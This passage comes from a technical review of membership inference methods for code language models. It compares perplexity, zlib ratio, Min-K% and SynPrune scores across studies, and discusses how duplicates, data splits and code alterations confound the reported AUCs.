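Suppose 75 of 100 held-out files are forks, standard configuration files or variations on common code. Removing them leaves 25 unusual files, while the members still include the usual mix. The unusual files would probably have higher perplexity on any model. The mild filter worked for most prose because there was much less overlap to remove.

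So a sound test on code needs a random split and has to treat copies the same way on both sides. The tester can remove duplicates from the whole collection before the split, but the test then covers only code without copies, which models rarely memorise. Alternatively, the tester can group near-copies into families and randomly assign each whole family to the training part or the held-out part. This keeps widely copied code in the test without putting it on both sides. In either case, the tester should run a word-count classifier on the same files as a check, and should report the true positive rate at a strict false positive rate as well as the AUC.

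This requires the developers' cooperation. If they set no data aside, a tester can take samples from just before and just after the training cutoff. *SoK* used research papers from February and March 2023. The word-count AUC fell to 0.534, and the membership scores were again close to guessing. But samples only a month apart can still differ. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times more likely to contain certain terms, such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month. A major release of a popular library could have the same effect on code.

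An alternative that needs less compute is to continue training an existing model on a random half of some new code, much as the SrDetection experiment did with programming problems. However, this does not reproduce pretraining well.

### A partly controlled test on Java files

No published test of the scores on a large pretrained code model appears to meet all these conditions. The closest may be *Evaluating SURP MIA performance on code samples* (Jónsson, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. It used 100,000 Java files with licences that restrict reuse. The 50,000 members exactly matched files in The Stack v2, and the 50,000 non-members had no exact or near match there. The thesis tested StarCoder2 3B and Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter code model, both trained on that collection.

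The labels are good, but the samples differ greatly. A classifier based on word counts separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.915. Jónsson suggests two reasons. First, the makers of The Stack v2 tried to exclude code with restrictive licences, so the members are files that the filter missed, perhaps because their licence was hard to recognise. Second, the non-members come from a later collection. Near-duplicates were also removed only from the non-members, the same one-sided step that distorted the GitHub part of the Pile.

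To reduce the difference, the thesis tried two filters. One kept the files about which the word-count classifier was least sure. The other kept the files it got wrong. A new classifier, trained on the remaining files, then measured how much of the difference was left. These are the AUCs on StarCoder2 3B:

| Files | Word counts | Loss | Min-K% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.915 | 0.652 | 0.693 |
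| Classifier unsure (6,176 files) | 0.666 | 0.586 | 0.614 |
| Classifier wrong (6,836 files) | 0.873 | 0.537 | 0.547 |

Word counts performed best in every row. On the unfiltered files, they identified 66.5% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 15.7% for loss and 20.7% for Min-K% probability. Results on Mellum were similar.

The thesis also tested SURP, a variant of Min-K% probability that keeps only unlikely tokens at positions where the model gave a different token a high probability. With the best settings, this extra condition usually removed no more than about 1% of the tokens, and on the unfiltered files SURP and Min-K% probability had identical AUCs. The best K on these files was about 2 to 4, well below the usual 20. Choosing K required labels that an outsider wouldn't have, which gave Min-K% probability some advantage over loss.

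Jónsson concludes that the scores show no sign of detecting membership and would probably perform at random on perfectly matched code. The first claim is fair as a description of what the experiment could demonstrate, but the prediction about matched code goes further than the data, because a score that does worse than a trained classifier may still add information to it. A better test, which Jónsson didn't run, is to give the classifier the score as an extra input and see whether it improves. On the files where the classifier was unsure, word counts and Min-K% probability would together reach an AUC of about 0.70 if their evidence were independent (again assuming bell curves), and would stay at 0.67 if Min-K% probability only reflected the same differences in vocabulary. Even an improvement could come from a difference other than membership that word counts don't capture, such as layout.

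The study is also student work covering one language and two models, and its filtered sets are small. Repeating the analysis with five-fold cross-validation lowered the StarCoder2 figures on the "unsure" files to 0.564 for loss and 0.591 for Min-K% probability, so differences of 0.02 deserve little weight. The gap between 0.915 and 0.693 is far too large for these limitations to matter.

The failure of the second filter may be the most useful result. The original classifier naturally did badly on the files it had got wrong, with an AUC of 0.217, but a newly trained one reached 0.873, because the filter had reversed the difference between members and non-members and left most of it in place. Suppose that most files mentioning the year 2023 are non-members, and the classifier has learned this. If a tester keeps only its mistakes, the files that mention 2023 are now mostly members, so a new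 classifier can still use the year as a strong clue.

The Poisoned Chalice competition, described in the previous section, also kept only files that a word-count classifier had misclassified. Its samples may therefore contain the same kind of reversed difference, although the thesis studied a different selection of files. The simple scores don't train on labels, so they cannot learn to exploit the reversal, but it could still raise or lower them. On the competition's files, Dikici, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *SERSEM*, measured AUCs for StarCoder2 3B of 0.588 for loss and 0.593 for Min-K% probability. Both scores did worst on Rust (0.564 and 0.566) and best on Ruby (0.630 and 0.637).

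A method trained on labelled files from the same set could learn the reversed rule. Dikici and colleagues trained theirs on 25,000 of them and reached 0.791 on the others. They compared it with loss and Min-K% probability, but not with a word-count classifier trained on the same 25,000 files, which would show how much of that result is possible without the model.

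## Is code harder than prose for these measures, and why?

Researchers who get weak results on code tend to attribute them to the nature of code. Li and colleagues, for example, conclude from CodeSnitch that code's structure creates problems that ordinary text does not. CodeSnitch alone cannot test this claim, because it contains only code and the test requires scoring code and prose on the same model in the same way.

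The main study to score both is *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by Duan, Suri and colleagues, and in it code came out easier. They took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of several parts of the Pile and kept at most the first 200 words of each text. These are the AUCs for a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters:

| Part of the Pile | Loss | zlib ratio | Min-20% |
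|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.683 |
| Scientific papers | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.530 |
| Forum discussions | 0.518 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.521 |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.512 |

The gap is even wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where the zlib ratio caught 17.4% of the GitHub members but only 0.7% of the Wikipedia members, which is no better than guessing.

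### A filter that made code look easy

The non-members had gone through the filter described in the previous section, which removes held-out texts that overlap too much with the training data. Duan and colleagues defined the overlap as

overlap = (n-word sequences in the text that also occur in the training data) / (all n-word sequences in the text)

and set the limit at 80% of 13-word sequences. A text can have a high overlap without being a copy of anything, because its pieces may come from many different files. This is common in code, with its copyright notices, function definitions and HTML tags. For 7-word sequences, Wikipedia had an average overlap of 32.5%, less than half of GitHub's 76.9%.

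The filter therefore kept the least typical GitHub files. One was a news report in Burmese from a repository of language resources. An English-centred model would probably give that text a high loss whether or not it was in the training data. Duan and colleagues suspect that such outliers explain the high AUCs, rather than code being inherently easier to detect as training data.

The results under a stricter filter support them. The table shows the AUC of loss next to the word-count AUCs from *SoK* in the previous section.

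| Non-members removed | Loss, GitHub | Word counts, GitHub | Loss, Wikipedia | Word counts, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% overlap, 13 words | 0.678 | 0.679 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| Over 20% overlap, 7 words | 0.878 | 0.860 | 0.666 | 0.580 |

On GitHub, loss does about as well as word counts under either filter. The figures in the first row are nearly identical partly by chance, but they give little reason to think that loss detected membership.

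Results across model sizes support the same conclusion. Most of the gap between code and prose already appears in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters and little capacity to memorise. On that model, loss had an AUC of 0.629 on GitHub and 0.503 on Wikipedia.

Code's advantage also disappears when a second model corrects for difficulty. When Duan and colleagues subtracted the loss of StableLM, a 3-billion-parameter model, the AUC on GitHub fell to 0.559, slightly below the 0.579 on Wikipedia. The score identified only 0.8% of GitHub members at a 1% false positive rate. They suggest that files unusual enough to pass the filter are hard for both models, so the subtraction cancels most of the difference. However, StableLM had trained on much of the same data, so the subtraction may also have removed some evidence of membership.

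The study doesn't report an AUC for unfiltered GitHub data. Later work has the same problem, because all three published versions of the benchmark limit overlap. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for all three, including on GitHub. A high GitHub score on this benchmark is poor evidence that a method works on code.

So it is an open question whether code is harder than prose. The prose results that look better than CodeSnitch's, such as those on WikiMIA, have flaws of their own. A fair test would train one model on both code and prose, and apply the controls from the previous section to both. Without such a test, the proposed reasons why code should be hard have to be judged on their own evidence.

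### Which tokens could carry evidence

Take a function that reads currency rates from a file and adds a markup:

```python
def load_rates(path):
    rates = {}
    for line in open(path):
        code, value = line.split(",")
        rates[code] = float(value) * 1.0825
    return rates
```

Suppose a model splits the function into 37 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. The table gives invented but plausible losses for a model that was not trained on it.

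| Tokens | Number | Average loss | Total loss | Could they carry evidence of membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round and square brackets, colons, equals signs, `in` | 14 | 0.02 | 0.3 | No |
| Later uses of a name, such as `rates` in the last line | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Hardly |
| Common idiom, such as `for`, `open` and `.split` | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 | A little |
| New names: `load_rates`, `path`, `rates`, `code`, `value` | 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | Yes, but with a lot of noise |
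| `*` and `1.0825` | 2 | 5.5 | 11.0 | Yes |

A token's loss can't fall below zero, so training on the function could reduce each row's loss by no more than that row's total. Of the overall loss of 38, the 14 tokens in the first row account for only 0.3, while the seven tokens in the last two rows account for 28.5.

The constant `1.0825` is the best evidence. Nobody could infer an 8.25% markup from knowing Python, so a model that gives the constant a high probability was probably trained on similar code containing it. That code could be a copy of the function in another repository, though.

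### Tokens fixed by grammar

One proposed explanation is that too many tokens in code resemble those in the first row. After `for line`, Python requires `in`, so `in` is likely whether or not the model saw the function. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes 38.4% of the tokens in a Python benchmark to syntax. The share in `load_rates` happens to be almost the same (14 of 37).

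That count is somewhat too high because it includes habits, such as writing `as` after `import` and a module's name, that Python allows but doesn't require. It also includes closing brackets, which are only partly fixed. Python eventually requires one after `float(value`, but the programmer could have written `+ fee` first.

Easy tokens cause trouble only because their share varies between functions. If they had no loss and made up 38.4% of every function, they would multiply every function's loss by 0.616, leaving the ranking and the AUC unchanged. But suppose the remaining tokens in two functions have an average loss of 1.5. If grammar fixes 30% of the tokens in one function and 50% in the other, their average losses are 1.05 and 0.75. The second then looks more like a member of the training data only because grammar fixes more of its tokens.

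Min-K% probability already leaves out nearly all highly predictable tokens. If these tokens were the main obstacle to identifying memorised code, Min-K% should beat perplexity on code, but it did slightly worse on CodeSnitch.

Grammar may not explain why code is more predictable than prose. English also has predictable words, such as `of` after `in spite`. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, tested whether simple syntax explains why Java is more predictable than English. They removed keywords, operators and punctuation from the Java, and words such as articles, conjunctions and pronouns from the English. Java was still more repetitive, even when they gave the models the full grammatical structure of both languages.

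*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that simple models needed 3 to 4 fewer bits per token for Java than for English, so they gave the Java tokens roughly 8 to 16 times the probability. Removing the syntax widened the gap to between 4 and 8 bits. Compared with English, the parts of code that programmers choose are apparently more repetitive than the grammar they have to follow.

Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, give syntax more weight. They attribute much of code's apparent regularity to separators such as semicolons and brackets, and find code less repetitive without them. Both results can be true, since code without separators could be much less regular and still be more repetitive than English without function words. All this work used much weaker models than today's, so the gaps may differ in size for current models.

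### Newly declared names

A programmer can call a variable almost anything, so its name is hard to predict the first time it appears. Li and colleagues found that newly declared names in CodeSnitch had consistently low probabilities in both members and non-members. Min-K% probability selects low-probability tokens, so it selects these names.

In `load_rates`, Min-20% uses seven tokens: the five new names, the `*` and the constant. The score is −28.5 / 7 = −4.07. If one pass of training had raised each of the seven log-probabilities by 0.1, the score would be −3.97. But if the programmer had picked more conventional names, with an average loss of 2.0 instead of 3.5, the same seven tokens would give −3.0 without any training on the function. In this example, the choice of names changes the score about ten times as much as the pass of training does.

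By contrast, later uses of a name such as `rates` have high probability even in unseen code, because the model can copy the name from a few lines above.

Some evidence suggests that names are a bigger issue in code than in prose. According to Casalnuovo and colleagues, writers of natural language need fewer new words as a body of text grows, while developers keep making up new identifiers for new files. Their counts show a modest difference for Java, with about 283,000 distinct tokens in a collection of 17 million, compared with 241,000 in an English collection of the same size. Ruby had 863,000. These counts treat the contents of each quoted string as a single token, which inflates the figures for code.

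Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a likely reason why Min-K% failed to beat perplexity, and the two differed by only 0.004 on average. But it doesn't explain why perplexity was weak too, except to the extent that the same names dominate the loss. An odd name is also one of the few places where memorisation would be obvious. If the model gave `load_rates` a probability of 0.9 at the start of an empty file, general knowledge would be an unlikely explanation. Names are still a problem for these measures because they vary so much and ordinary training seems to change their probabilities so little.

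### Compressed size

The zlib ratio divides the loss by the text's compressed size, on the assumption that this size indicates how predictable the text is regardless of memorisation. Li and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for code because compressibility doesn't capture code's structure well.

`load_rates` shows how the zlib correction can fail. The opening `for line in open(` has 17 characters, and zlib has to encode nearly all of them because the phrase occurs only once, yet any code model would predict most of it easily. The constant `1.0825` adds only six characters, although it is the hardest token in the function to predict. zlib mainly shortens later uses of names, which the model also predicts easily, so the correction works for those tokens but not for the idioms around them.

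Prose contains stock phrases too, but size may be a better guide to rarity in prose than in code because frequent English words tend to be short. In code, a very common keyword such as `return` can be longer than a rare number.

The test results don't fit a general rule that compressed size is unsuitable for code. In the CodeSnitch results for StarCoder2 7B, dividing by compressed size made detection worse in Python but slightly better in Java and C++. On the GitHub part of the Pile, the zlib ratio beat loss and Min-K% probability for all six Pythia models that Duan and colleagues tested.

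Either result could come from differences in length or from the outliers in the GitHub test. The argument from structure is plausible, but measuring how much structure matters requires comparing the two scores on members and non-members of matching length.

### Copies and close relatives

Unseen code often resembles something in the training data. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes and colleagues (2017) examined 4.5 million GitHub projects in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, leaving out forks (copies of whole projects made through GitHub). The projects held more than 400 million files, of which only about 85 million were unique. This doesn't mean that a typical function has four copies, because a few very widely shared files can account for many duplicates.

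*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication* (2018) describes how identical or very similar files end up in both the training set and the test set, making machine learning models of code look better than they are. In a membership test, the same duplication makes the scores look less effective, because the model has already trained on files that match or closely resemble the supposed non-members.

Different programs would still resemble each other if copied code were removed. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) trained simple models that predict each token from the few before it. The models needed at best just under 8 bits per token on English and far fewer on ten Java projects, in some cases less than 2.

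Hindle and colleagues checked whether this only reflected Java's simple syntax by training a model on one project and testing it on the other nine. If syntax were the only cause, the model should have done about as well on the other projects as on held-out code from its own, but it always did worse. Each project has its own vocabulary and its own ways of looping over data or calling methods. The researchers found the same for kinds of software. Web programs, for example, resembled one another more than they resembled other programs.

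This is a problem for membership tests that split code by file. A held-out file may have no copy in the training data, but the model may have trained on 50 other files from the same project, with the same class names and coding habits. That will lower its loss on the held-out file. Splitting by project would avoid this, but the two sets would then differ in vocabulary, and a score might reflect that difference instead of membership.

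Casalnuovo and colleagues found that legal English, NASA directives, cooking recipes and essays by people learning English are about as repetitive as code. In the Pile, court opinions and other legal texts had an average 7-word overlap of 62.3%, much closer to GitHub's than to Wikipedia's. If closely similar texts are the main obstacle, a contract may be about as hard to test for memorisation as a Java class, and a novel much easier than either.

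Copying can also help detection, because models learn repeated passages better. Duan and colleagues compared the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with a version trained on the Pile before duplicates were removed. Loss had a higher AUC on the version with duplicates, at 0.740 against 0.678 on GitHub and 0.535 against 0.516 on Wikipedia. The net effect of copying depends on how the tester chose the sample, because copies among the members strengthen the signal and copies among the non-members weaken it.

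### Few passes over each file

The remaining explanation is that a model is trained on most files only once or a few times. Each pass over a file slightly changes the probabilities the model assigns to it, and much more training on other data follows.

Duan and colleagues compared models with 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on a total of 55 billion tokens of web text. Some models were trained on a large collection once, and others made up to 14 passes over a smaller one. The AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

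They also followed the Pythia models through a single pass over the Pile. At each stage they took members from the most recent 100 training steps, to avoid mixing old and new ones. The AUC began near 0.5, rose sharply within a few thousand steps, and then fell gradually as the model saw more data. Their explanation is that a model overfits more while it has seen little data for its size. When they tested only the model from the end of the pass, members it had seen recently were slightly easier to detect than older ones.

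This is the best-supported reason why the scores are near 0.5 on ordinary training data, but it isn't specific to code, so it can't explain a difference between code and prose.

More passes don't always help, either. Duan and colleagues tested another model that was trained on some of its sources more than once. As the number of passes grew, the AUC for forum discussions rose at first and then levelled off or fell, while the AUC for mathematics problems fell. They suggest that mathematics problems consist mostly of digits and variables from a small set, which makes any particular one hard to memorise. Code also uses many symbols from a small set, so it might behave similarly, but this experiment didn't include code.

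A test on Java suggests that perplexity may fail to identify training code even when the model has had extra exposure to it. *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned CodeGPT on a Java dataset and used perplexity to try to separate the files it had trained on from others. This did little better than guessing, although fine-tuning normally leaves a stronger trace than pretraining. Perplexity did much better on CodeGPT in the Python test described earlier, with an AUC of 0.717, but the non-members in that test were newer than the members.

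The same researchers also trained a classifier on known members and non-members. It used the start of the code, the model's completion and the true continuation, and identified 95% of the members at a 10% false positive rate. The code and the model's completions together therefore contained usable information that the perplexity ranking did not capture. However, the researchers built the classifier on the assumption that an attacker already had part of the training data.

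## What happens when the code seen in training was copied with changes?

A model may have been trained on a version of a function that its developer never wrote. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how this happens in an ordinary training pipeline in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. They grouped near-identical files and kept one from each group, favouring repositories with more stars and forks, so a popular fork could displace the original. They then used a program to redact names, email addresses, keys and passwords. During training, they moved the middle of roughly one file in four to the end to teach the model to fill gaps.

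Most methods count a file as a member only if the training data contains it verbatim, so a 500-line file would be a non-member if the training copy differed only by one redacted email address. Near-duplicates made up almost 32% of the code collected for another training set, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), and a search for exact matches can miss many of them.

Researchers disagree on whether an altered copy of training code counts as a member of the training set. A function with renamed variables could be a member under the clone-based definition of Li and colleagues, but a non-member for Maity and colleagues, who used altered versions of training code as their non-members.

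Whether a changed copy should count as a match depends on the purpose of the test. An owner of licensed code has much the same complaint if the model trained on a reformatted copy, and a benchmark problem with new variable names can still give away the answer. But an access key with one wrong character is useless, so for secrets only the exact string matters.

### Altering only the member code

Li and colleagues measured what changes do to the scores on CodeSnitch. They altered the Python members, left the non-members as they were, and still counted the altered functions as members. A formatter with random settings changed the layout. Another program replaced names with randomly chosen synonyms. A third rewrote between 10% and 50% of the lines in equivalent forms, and a combined version renamed everything and rewrote about a fifth of the lines. These are the AUCs on StarCoder2 7B:

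| Change to the members | Perplexity | zlib ratio | Min-30% | Min-30%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.588 | 0.604 | 0.601 |
| Reformatted | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.610 |
| Renamed | 0.548 | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.565 |
| 10% of lines rewritten | 0.517 | 0.504 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| 30% of lines rewritten | 0.494 | 0.485 | 0.491 | 0.488 |
| 50% of lines rewritten | 0.483 | 0.481 | 0.477 | 0.473 |
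| Renamed and partly rewritten | 0.466 | 0.458 | 0.460 | 0.449 |

Reformatting the code hardly changes the scores. Rewriting one line in ten lowers them more than renaming does, and heavier changes bring every score below 0.5, which means that the measures tend to rank code derived from the training data as less likely to be memorised than code the model has never seen.

If the model had completely forgotten the training code and the two groups were otherwise alike, the AUC would fall only to 0.5. The rest of the fall must come from the changes themselves, which make the code odd. Judging by the rules that Li and colleagues wrote to undo them, the changes include comparisons such as `if ready == True` in place of `if ready`, double negations and pointless temporary variables. Few programmers write this way, so any code model would assign such code a low probability.

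In the bell-curve terms used earlier, the original members averaged about 0.39 standard deviations ahead of the non-members, and the most altered ones averaged 0.12 behind. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the non-members would catch about 10% of the original members but only 4% of the most altered ones, so a flag on code altered that much would be slight evidence against membership.

The fall was similar on other models. With combined changes, perplexity's AUC dropped from 0.594 to 0.461 on SantaCoder, from 0.634 to 0.473 on the largest DeepSeek-Coder model and from 0.653 to 0.501 on CodeLlama 13B. CodeLlama has no documented link to the sources of the members, yet its AUC fell about as far. This would be expected if the changes make code harder for any model to predict, whatever it was trained on.

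The reference score, which uses a smaller model to correct for difficulty, gave a similar result. On StarCoder2 7B, its AUC was 0.597 for the original members and 0.602 after the combined changes.

The languages differed mainly in their starting scores. With combined changes, the score for perplexity fell from 0.541 to 0.446 in C++ and from 0.660 to 0.584 in Java, so only Java stayed above 0.5.

### Altering both sides

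Li and colleagues also applied the same change to both members and non-members, and AUC fell far less. On StarCoder2 7B, perplexity's AUC stayed between 0.577 and 0.605 for changes to layout and names. Most methods dropped to around 0.55 with the combined changes.

A tester whose code has been obfuscated should therefore obfuscate the comparison code too. But the stable AUC isn't evidence that the scores still detect training after obfuscation, because a score that depended only on the age of the code would also have been fairly stable. The CodeSnitch non-members are newer than the members and tend to use new libraries, and renaming can't change the names of outside libraries without breaking the code.

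A third version of the test defined membership by clone type. Under the Type 1 definition, for instance, reformatted members still counted as members, while renamed or rewritten ones counted as non-members. Perplexity's AUC on StarCoder2 7B was 0.654 under the verbatim definition, 0.666 under Type 1, 0.639 under Type 2 and 0.611 under the loosest version of Type 3. The verbatim figure is higher than the 0.608 on the original benchmark. Much of that gain probably arose because the non-members now included heavily altered functions, which are easy to tell from natural ones.

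The damage comes from strange code, so one possible remedy is to tidy the code before scoring it. Li and colleagues tested this on 300 members and 300 non-members with three models. They had a 32-billion-parameter code model rewrite each function with ordinary layout and descriptive names. When the members had been altered with combined changes, this raised perplexity's average AUC from 0.449 to 0.573. A second stage, with rules designed to undo the particular rewrites used in the test, changed the AUC by at most 0.002.

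Much of this apparent recovery of the lost signal may come from treating both groups alike, as in the test where both were altered. Without the tidying, only the members were altered. Tidying put both groups through the same rewriting model, so the non-members lost the advantage of being natural code. The rewriting model also had no access to the original names. Another check is consistent with this explanation. When a program that shrinks Python code was run on both groups, perplexity's score on CodeLlama 7B fell only from 0.636 to 0.615, and tidying brought it back to 0.634.

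### Near-duplicates that people made

Software made all of these alterations. *The Heap* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2025) can be used to study copies that arose naturally. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues collected code in 57 languages from GitHub repositories under copyleft licences, which require people who redistribute the code to share their changes on similar terms. They removed exact duplicates within the collection, which cut it from 97.0 million files to 32.7 million, and then flagged each remaining file that had an exact or near match in any of several public training collections, including The Stack v2.

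Before any comparison, they stripped out comments and whitespace. An "exact" match in The Heap can therefore be a Type 1 clone, with a different layout or licence header. For near matches they used the Jaccard similarity of the two files:

similarity = (distinct 7-character sequences that occur in both files) / (distinct 7-character sequences that occur in either)

A value above 0.7 counts as a near-duplicate. Two files with 1,000 distinct sequences each would need to share about 824 of them.

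Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *AST-PAC*, scored Java files from The Heap on four models. They compared both exact members and near-members with the same kind of non-members. These are the AUCs of the loss:

| Model | Exact members | Near-members |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 0.622 | 0.629 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| Mellum 4B | 0.629 | 0.626 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.572 | 0.575 |

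The scores for exact members and near-members were practically the same, with near-members slightly higher on three of the four models. The more elaborate PAC method showed a gap on Mellum (0.712 for exact members and 0.679 for near-members) but almost none on the other models.

Koohestani and colleagues conclude that evidence of a file's origin survives refactoring, and that models memorise underlying structure as well as exact sequences of tokens. This conclusion is too strong, because near-duplicates in The Heap are mostly files with light edits. For example, the function `biggest` from the table of clone types and its renamed version `top` have 41 and 61 distinct 7-character sequences with whitespace removed. They share six, which gives a similarity of 0.06. A longer file would contain more text that renaming doesn't change, but thorough renaming could still easily push its similarity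 below 0.7, and the file would then count as a non-member.

### Why near-duplicates might score like exact copies

A trace of training could well survive small edits to the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that planted artificial passages in a model's training data. A membership test had an AUC of 0.90 with ten exact copies of a passage, 0.87 when each copy had four tokens replaced, and 0.68 when about a third of the tokens were replaced. With a single exact copy, the AUC was 0.59. Ten edited copies can therefore leave a stronger trace than one exact copy, which matters for code that many people have forked and edited.

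Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence for code, in a setting closer to the developer's. In *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*, they fine-tuned models on edited Java files and then scored the originals. The AUC of the loss usually fell, by at most 0.10, and stayed far above chance. But most of the AUCs were above 0.9 with unedited training files, and pretraining leaves a weaker trace, which may not survive edits as well.

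Shared boilerplate is another possible explanation. Koohestani and colleagues warn that common constructs and licence templates could make two files similar even if the model saw neither. Licence headers are unlikely to cause the matches, since The Heap's file comparison excludes comments. Standard Java classes full of getters and setters are a more likely cause. A model could easily predict these whether or not its training data included the near-duplicate.

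Labelling errors may also make the two columns more similar. Lozhkov and colleagues cut the Java code for StarCoder2 from about 480 to 200 gigabytes, so a match in The Stack v2 doesn't establish that the model trained on the file. Some "exact members" may not have been in the training data, and the model may have seen only near-duplicates of others.

But the loss may reflect something other than membership. The members are copyleft files that ended up in a collection meant to exclude them, as in Jónsson's thesis, which used similar Java files. Some probably got there because somebody copied them into a project with a permissive licence or none. Unlike non-members, exact members and near-members share this history. If the files people copy tend to be more conventional, both groups would have a lower loss on any model. Koohestani and colleagues don't report a word-count baseline, although one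 beat every score in Jónsson's thesis.

This last explanation also reconciles the two studies, since both results are what one would expect if the loss mostly measured how ordinary a piece of code looks. The altered members in CodeSnitch looked unnatural and their scores fell sharply, whereas the near-duplicates in The Heap looked as natural as the exact copies and their scores barely changed. Some trace of training may still survive the changes, and ruling that out would require a comparison with a model known to have trained on none of the files. SmolLM3, a general-purpose model, comes closest to this and has the lowest AUCs, but it may have trained on both members and non-members.

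### Reproducing the logic without the text

Some copying leaves almost none of the original text in place. Meeus and colleagues study functional memorisation, in which a model reproduces what a training function does in different code. They compare a target model with an earlier or less-trained version of it, and count a function as memorised in this sense if it meets three conditions:

- The target model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
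- Its text is not a near-copy (a score below 0.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap in sequences of one to four tokens).
- The earlier version's attempt falls short of 80%.

The last condition is there to exclude functions that a competent model could write without having trained on them.

Each model received the function's signature and up to 250 tokens of preceding code, but not the description of what the function does. An AI coding agent devised ten sets of inputs, ran the original and generated versions on them, and compared return values, errors, file changes and other effects. The agent had to build stand-ins for the libraries and outside services that real functions depend on. It reached a clear result for about 90% of functions, taking two to five minutes on each.

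The functions tested were limited to ones worth protecting. They came from late-stage training data in five programming languages, and another model had judged them to contain meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules. Each dataset had up to 5,000. On OLMo-3 32B, 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, with the highest rates in C and Rust. On StarCoder and CrystalCoder, 0.3% to 0.5% did. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3 32B restructured the code completely (a BLEU of 0.26) but matched the original's output on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version matched it on none.

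Comparing text and running the code each miss most of what the other finds. A search for near-verbatim copies missed 92.2% of the functions that were flagged as behaving like the original when run. Of the functions flagged by their text, 66.9% did not behave like the original, because the matching text was boilerplate, comments or fragments.

The study didn't include perplexity, the zlib ratio or Min-K% probability, but in principle they have the same limitation because they score one particular wording. A model that had learned the 8.25% markup in `load_rates` from differently written versions might still assign low probability to the names `rates` and `code`, and Min-K% probability would be based mainly on those names.

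Running the code is slow, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster substitute. The best was a language model asked to judge whether two functions do the same thing. On one Python dataset, it identified 68% of the functional matches at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 26% to 29% for measures of textual overlap. Only about 2% of the functions in that dataset were true matches, so roughly four in ten of the matches it reported would still be wrong.

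The comparison with an earlier version is also imperfect, because the target model had trained on much more than the functions under test. Any difference between the two versions may come from the model having improved at coding in general. Using functions with arbitrary fixed values makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Even where the logic did come from the training data, it may have come from several functions. For Python functions that OLMo-3 32B reproduced in behaviour but not in text, the training data contained on average 83 other functions with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for functions the model didn't reproduce. An owner who finds her logic in a model's output would still have to show that the model learned it from her code and not from one of the others.

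## Do more elaborate or code-specific methods do better?

Perplexity had an average AUC of 0.612 on the Python functions in CodeSnitch. Researchers have proposed many methods to improve on it, which leave out part of the code, compare it with altered copies, put other code in front of it, or train a classifier on examples known to be members. Some report AUCs as high as 0.98, but the highest figures come from models that researchers had just fine-tuned on the code under test. The gains are smaller for code that a model saw only in pretraining, and differences between the samples could explain much of them.

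### SynPrune: leaving out what grammar forces

Li, Chen and colleagues designed SynPrune for Python. They argue that a membership score should ignore tokens such as the `in` of a `for` loop, because they reflect nothing about the code's author. They drew up 47 rules from the Python 3.11 reference manual. Each rule pairs a condition with a token that must follow it, or very probably will, such as the colon after the test in an `if` statement.

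The method first splits the function into the model's own tokens, and splits further any token that contains several pieces of syntax, such as `):`. It then matches the pieces against the rules and uses Python's parser to check that the condition really holds at that point. A token drops out only if every piece of it matches a rule. The score is the average loss of the rest:

SynPrune score = −(sum of the log-probabilities of the kept tokens) / (number of kept tokens)

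In the one-line function `add`, the rules remove `,` and `):`. The other eight tokens have a total loss of 6.86, so the average rises from 0.69 to 0.86.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 member functions from the Pile, which all four of their models had trained on, and 1,000 non-members from popular GitHub repositories created after 1 January 2024. They searched GitHub for names and function calls to exclude non-members copied from older code. The table gives the AUCs. The reversed rows, which are not in the paper, are 1 minus the published figure.

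| Score | Pythia 2.8B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | StableLM-Alpha 3B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.384 | 0.437 | 0.333 | 0.433 |
| zlib ratio | 0.332 | 0.355 | 0.320 | 0.357 |
| Min-K% probability | 0.388 | 0.418 | 0.342 | 0.411 |
| SynPrune | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| Loss, reversed | 0.616 | 0.563 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| zlib ratio, reversed | 0.668 | 0.645 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| Min-K% probability, reversed | 0.612 | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.589 |

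SynPrune beats loss by 0.16 to 0.28, but the three older methods all score well below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rank members as less familiar than functions written years after the models were trained. Reversing the loss score would have given an average of 0.603, against 0.605 for SynPrune. The reversed zlib ratio beats SynPrune on all four models.

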